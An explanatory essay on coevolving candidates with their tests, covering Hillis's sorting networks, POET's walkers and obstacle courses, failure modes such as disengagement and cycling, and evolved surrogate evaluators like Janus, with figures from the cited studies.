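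Suppose a network fails on only one of the 65,536 lists. A random group of 15 lists would include that list about once in 4,400 tests, so copies of the network can spread almost unchecked. But a group that includes the list makes every copy it tests fail, so such groups multiply faster as the network becomes more common. The network's score then falls, and other designs get a chance. Hillis's populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations when the test was fixed, but showed no such tendency after tens of thousands of generations when the tests evolved too.

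Hillis wrote that the evolving tests gave consistently better and faster results, but he published only the best network from each method. He had also tried changing the lists over time and from place to place without evolving them, but didn't describe those results in detail. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from evolving the lists rather than just changing them.

### POET

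A test that every candidate fails is no use for training. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) therefore evolved tests of intermediate difficulty. The tests are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.

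POET starts with flat ground and repeats three steps:

1. Courses on which the walker scores at least 200 produce altered copies, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps. A new course can join only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. The oldest courses leave when there are more than 20.
2. Each walker trains on its own course with evolution strategies.
3. The system tries the walkers on each other's courses. If another walker does better on a course than its own, a copy takes over.

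Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same evolution strategies algorithm. The best of five direct runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, while POET's walkers scored over 230 on all three. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then stand still in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

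This comparison favours POET, since it uses only courses that POET had solved. A stricter comparison trained new walkers on a series of courses that gradually approached the target. These walkers got as much training as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors. They often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups. POET still used more training in total, because it also trained walkers on courses outside that line.

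Moving walkers between courses was essential. In three runs without these transfers, POET solved none of the hardest courses. In one run with them, a walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. After the standing walker returned to the flat course, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching one after the same amount of training.

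*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original POET still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. Dai (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolved language models together with the tasks they have to solve.

### When the tests become too hard or too easy

Suppose three networks can sort 60%, 70% and 80% of all lists. If the current tests contain only lists that none of them can sort, all three score 0, and selection cannot favour the best one. The tests also tie, because every network fails all of them. The same happens if all the tests are too easy. Researchers call this *disengagement*.

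The population may get worse while this lasts. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) studied this decline with strings of bits that should contain as many ones as possible. If 95 of a string's 100 bits are ones, changing a random bit removes a one 95% of the time. Without selection to remove the damaged copies, a nearly perfect population soon declines.

POET's limits of 50 and 300 are one remedy. Another is to give a test its highest score for defeating most of the candidates and a lower score for defeating all of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) reports that this helped in a simple model and that results with sorting networks were promising.

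A more direct method is to count the pairs of candidates that a test separates, meaning that one passes and the other fails. With four candidates, a test that two pass and two fail separates four pairs. A test that only one passes separates three, and a test that all pass or all fail separates none. But this score can also reward bad tests. A test that asks candidates to guess a coin toss will often split them evenly while measuring nothing. To reduce this problem, designers can run each test twice and count only the pairs that it separates the same way both times.

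### Cycles and forgotten weaknesses

Evolving tests can also lead the search in circles. Suppose network A fails only on list a, B only on list b and C only on list c:

1. Most networks are A, so tests with list a spread.
2. B passes these tests and replaces A. Tests with list b spread, and list a becomes rare.
3. C passes both lists and replaces B. Tests with list c spread, and list a disappears.
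4. A passes both remaining lists and replaces C. The search is back where it started.

Each new network does well against the current tests, so the scores seem to show progress. The usual remedy is a "hall of fame", an archive of past opponents that new candidates also have to face. If the archive contains all three lists, networks A, B and C each fail one of them, and a network that sorts all three beats them. Without the archive, such a network would only tie with A in the last step. But testing takes longer as the archive grows.

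*Fitness sharing* helps keep rare tests in the population. Each defeated network is worth one point, split equally among the tests that defeat it. If ten tests defeat network A and only one defeats network B, the ten get 0.1 points each and the one that defeats B gets a full point. That test still disappears once no network has the weakness it detects, so sharing doesn't replace an archive.

Pagie and Mitchell found that co-evolution can also make good candidates less general. Tests that focus on the current candidates' weaknesses are not a representative sample of the cases that matter, so a high score on them is a poor estimate of general ability.

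### Settling for easy play

Two populations can both do well without improving. Suppose two populations of game-playing programs test each other, with 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. If they all agree to a draw on the first move, every program scores 0.5. A program that starts to play properly might at first win 40% of its games and lose the rest. It would score 0.4 and selection would remove it, although its descendants might have become much better players.

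An archive would not help here if all the past opponents also agreed to early draws. Reducing a draw to 0.3 points would help, because the program that plays on would then score higher. The designers could also add strong opponents that refuse early draws, taken from outside the two populations.

Wang and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in an earlier method, minimal criterion co-evolution. A maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it, and a network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze. The mazes become more complex, but a network gains nothing by getting better at a maze it already solves. POET avoids this by continuing to train every walker on its own course.

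### Cheap substitutes for an expensive test

Evolving the tester can also reduce the computation needed for testing. A full test may take days, so designers often use a *surrogate*, a faster program that estimates the result. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues explain that when agents build machine learning models, a weak surrogate, such as a very short training run, promotes candidates that fail later, while a reliable one takes too much computation to use on every candidate.

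*Bi-EZP* (2026) evolves surrogates with a language model and scores them by Kendall correlation on validation data. This measure compares two rankings by counting the pairs they put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. With four candidates there are six pairs, so a surrogate gets (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, whether it swaps the best two or the worst two, even though only swapping the best two makes it choose the wrong winner.

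A surrogate that is accurate at the start can also become misleading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Janus*, using measurements of a fluorescent protein. They trained a surrogate on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved further from the natural protein, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

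Their system, Janus, evolves the surrogates during the search:

1. A language model writes new candidates based on parents that have passed the real test. Several surrogates score each one, and it joins a waiting list.
2. At intervals, the system runs the real test on one candidate from the list. It favours candidates with high predicted scores, uncertain predictions or unusual code. Only candidates with a valid real result can become parents.
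3. The language model also writes new surrogates. The system adjusts their numerical settings to fit the real results so far, then scores them mainly on whether their top choices include the best candidates.
4. A surrogate gains or loses credit when a candidate that it recommended gets a real result.

The system keeps separate credit for each group of similar candidates, since a surrogate may be accurate for one group and poor for another:

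credit = (1 − α) × score on past results + α × record in this group, where α = n / (n + κ)

Here n is how many of the group's tested candidates the surrogate recommended, and κ sets how quickly the surrogate's record in the group outweighs its score on past results. Suppose κ is 5, the score on past results is 0.8 and the record in the group is 0.2. After five tested recommendations the surrogate's credit is 0.5, and after 15 it is 0.35.

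Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no surrogates. The table shows how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the plain search's final improvement, based on three runs per task.

| Task | Plain search | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a queue of network traffic | 222 | 100 |
| Sending two wavelengths of light to different outputs | 48 | 40 |
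| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Restocking shops with perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with better programs on all five tasks. It used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real test, which matters little if a test takes hours. With a weaker language model, Janus was behind the plain search for much of the battery task but finished ahead.

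The surrogates improved. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues used the original and evolved surrogates to rank 40 later candidates that were new to both. On a scale where 1 is a perfect choice of the top three, the scores rose from 0.69 to 0.97, from 0 to 0.69 and from 0.61 to 0.92.

Evolving the surrogates was not enough by itself, however. On the light task, the full system improved the starting program's score by 656%, compared with 430% when the surrogates could not evolve. The gain was 383% when the surrogates evolved without credit updates, 341% with a single surrogate, and 405% when the system scored surrogates by how well they ranked all the candidates. Results varied a lot between runs, so the order of the weaker versions is uncertain, but all of them improved the score far less than the full system did.

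### What has to stay fixed

In each of these systems, something outside the evolving population determines whether a test result is right.

| System | What evolves in the tester | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hillis's sorting networks | the lists in each test | the rule that the output must be in order |
| POET | the obstacle courses | the simulated physics and the scoring of movement |
| Janus | the surrogates | the real test |

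If Janus scored its surrogates by how well they agreed with each other, a group that made the same mistake would get a perfect score, and the protein surrogate's rising predictions would look like success. Real measurements prevent this, and *A2Optimizer* (2026) also relies on them. Its coding agents use a simulator to look for faster ways to run language models, and regular measurements on actual GPUs keep the simulator accurate.

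These measurements must also include some candidates that the surrogates reject. *Scaling Science* (2026) warns that later evaluators may repeat an earlier one's negative judgement until it seems established, even though nobody has tested the candidate. Janus reduces this risk by periodically sending new candidates to the real test without ranking them first.

Some tasks have no reliable automatic check. For these tasks, Zhang (2026, *Who Grades the Grader?*) evolves the evaluation metrics together with an agent's skills, and argues that the system should be designed on the assumption that failures will occur.

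The fixed measure can be wrong too. All five of the "real" tests in the Janus experiments were computer simulations. The battery test simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then uses a formula to predict how long the battery will last. A charging schedule that exploited an error in the simulation would pass this test and enter the population. Exposing the error would require a trial on a physical battery, which takes about four days for 100 cycles.
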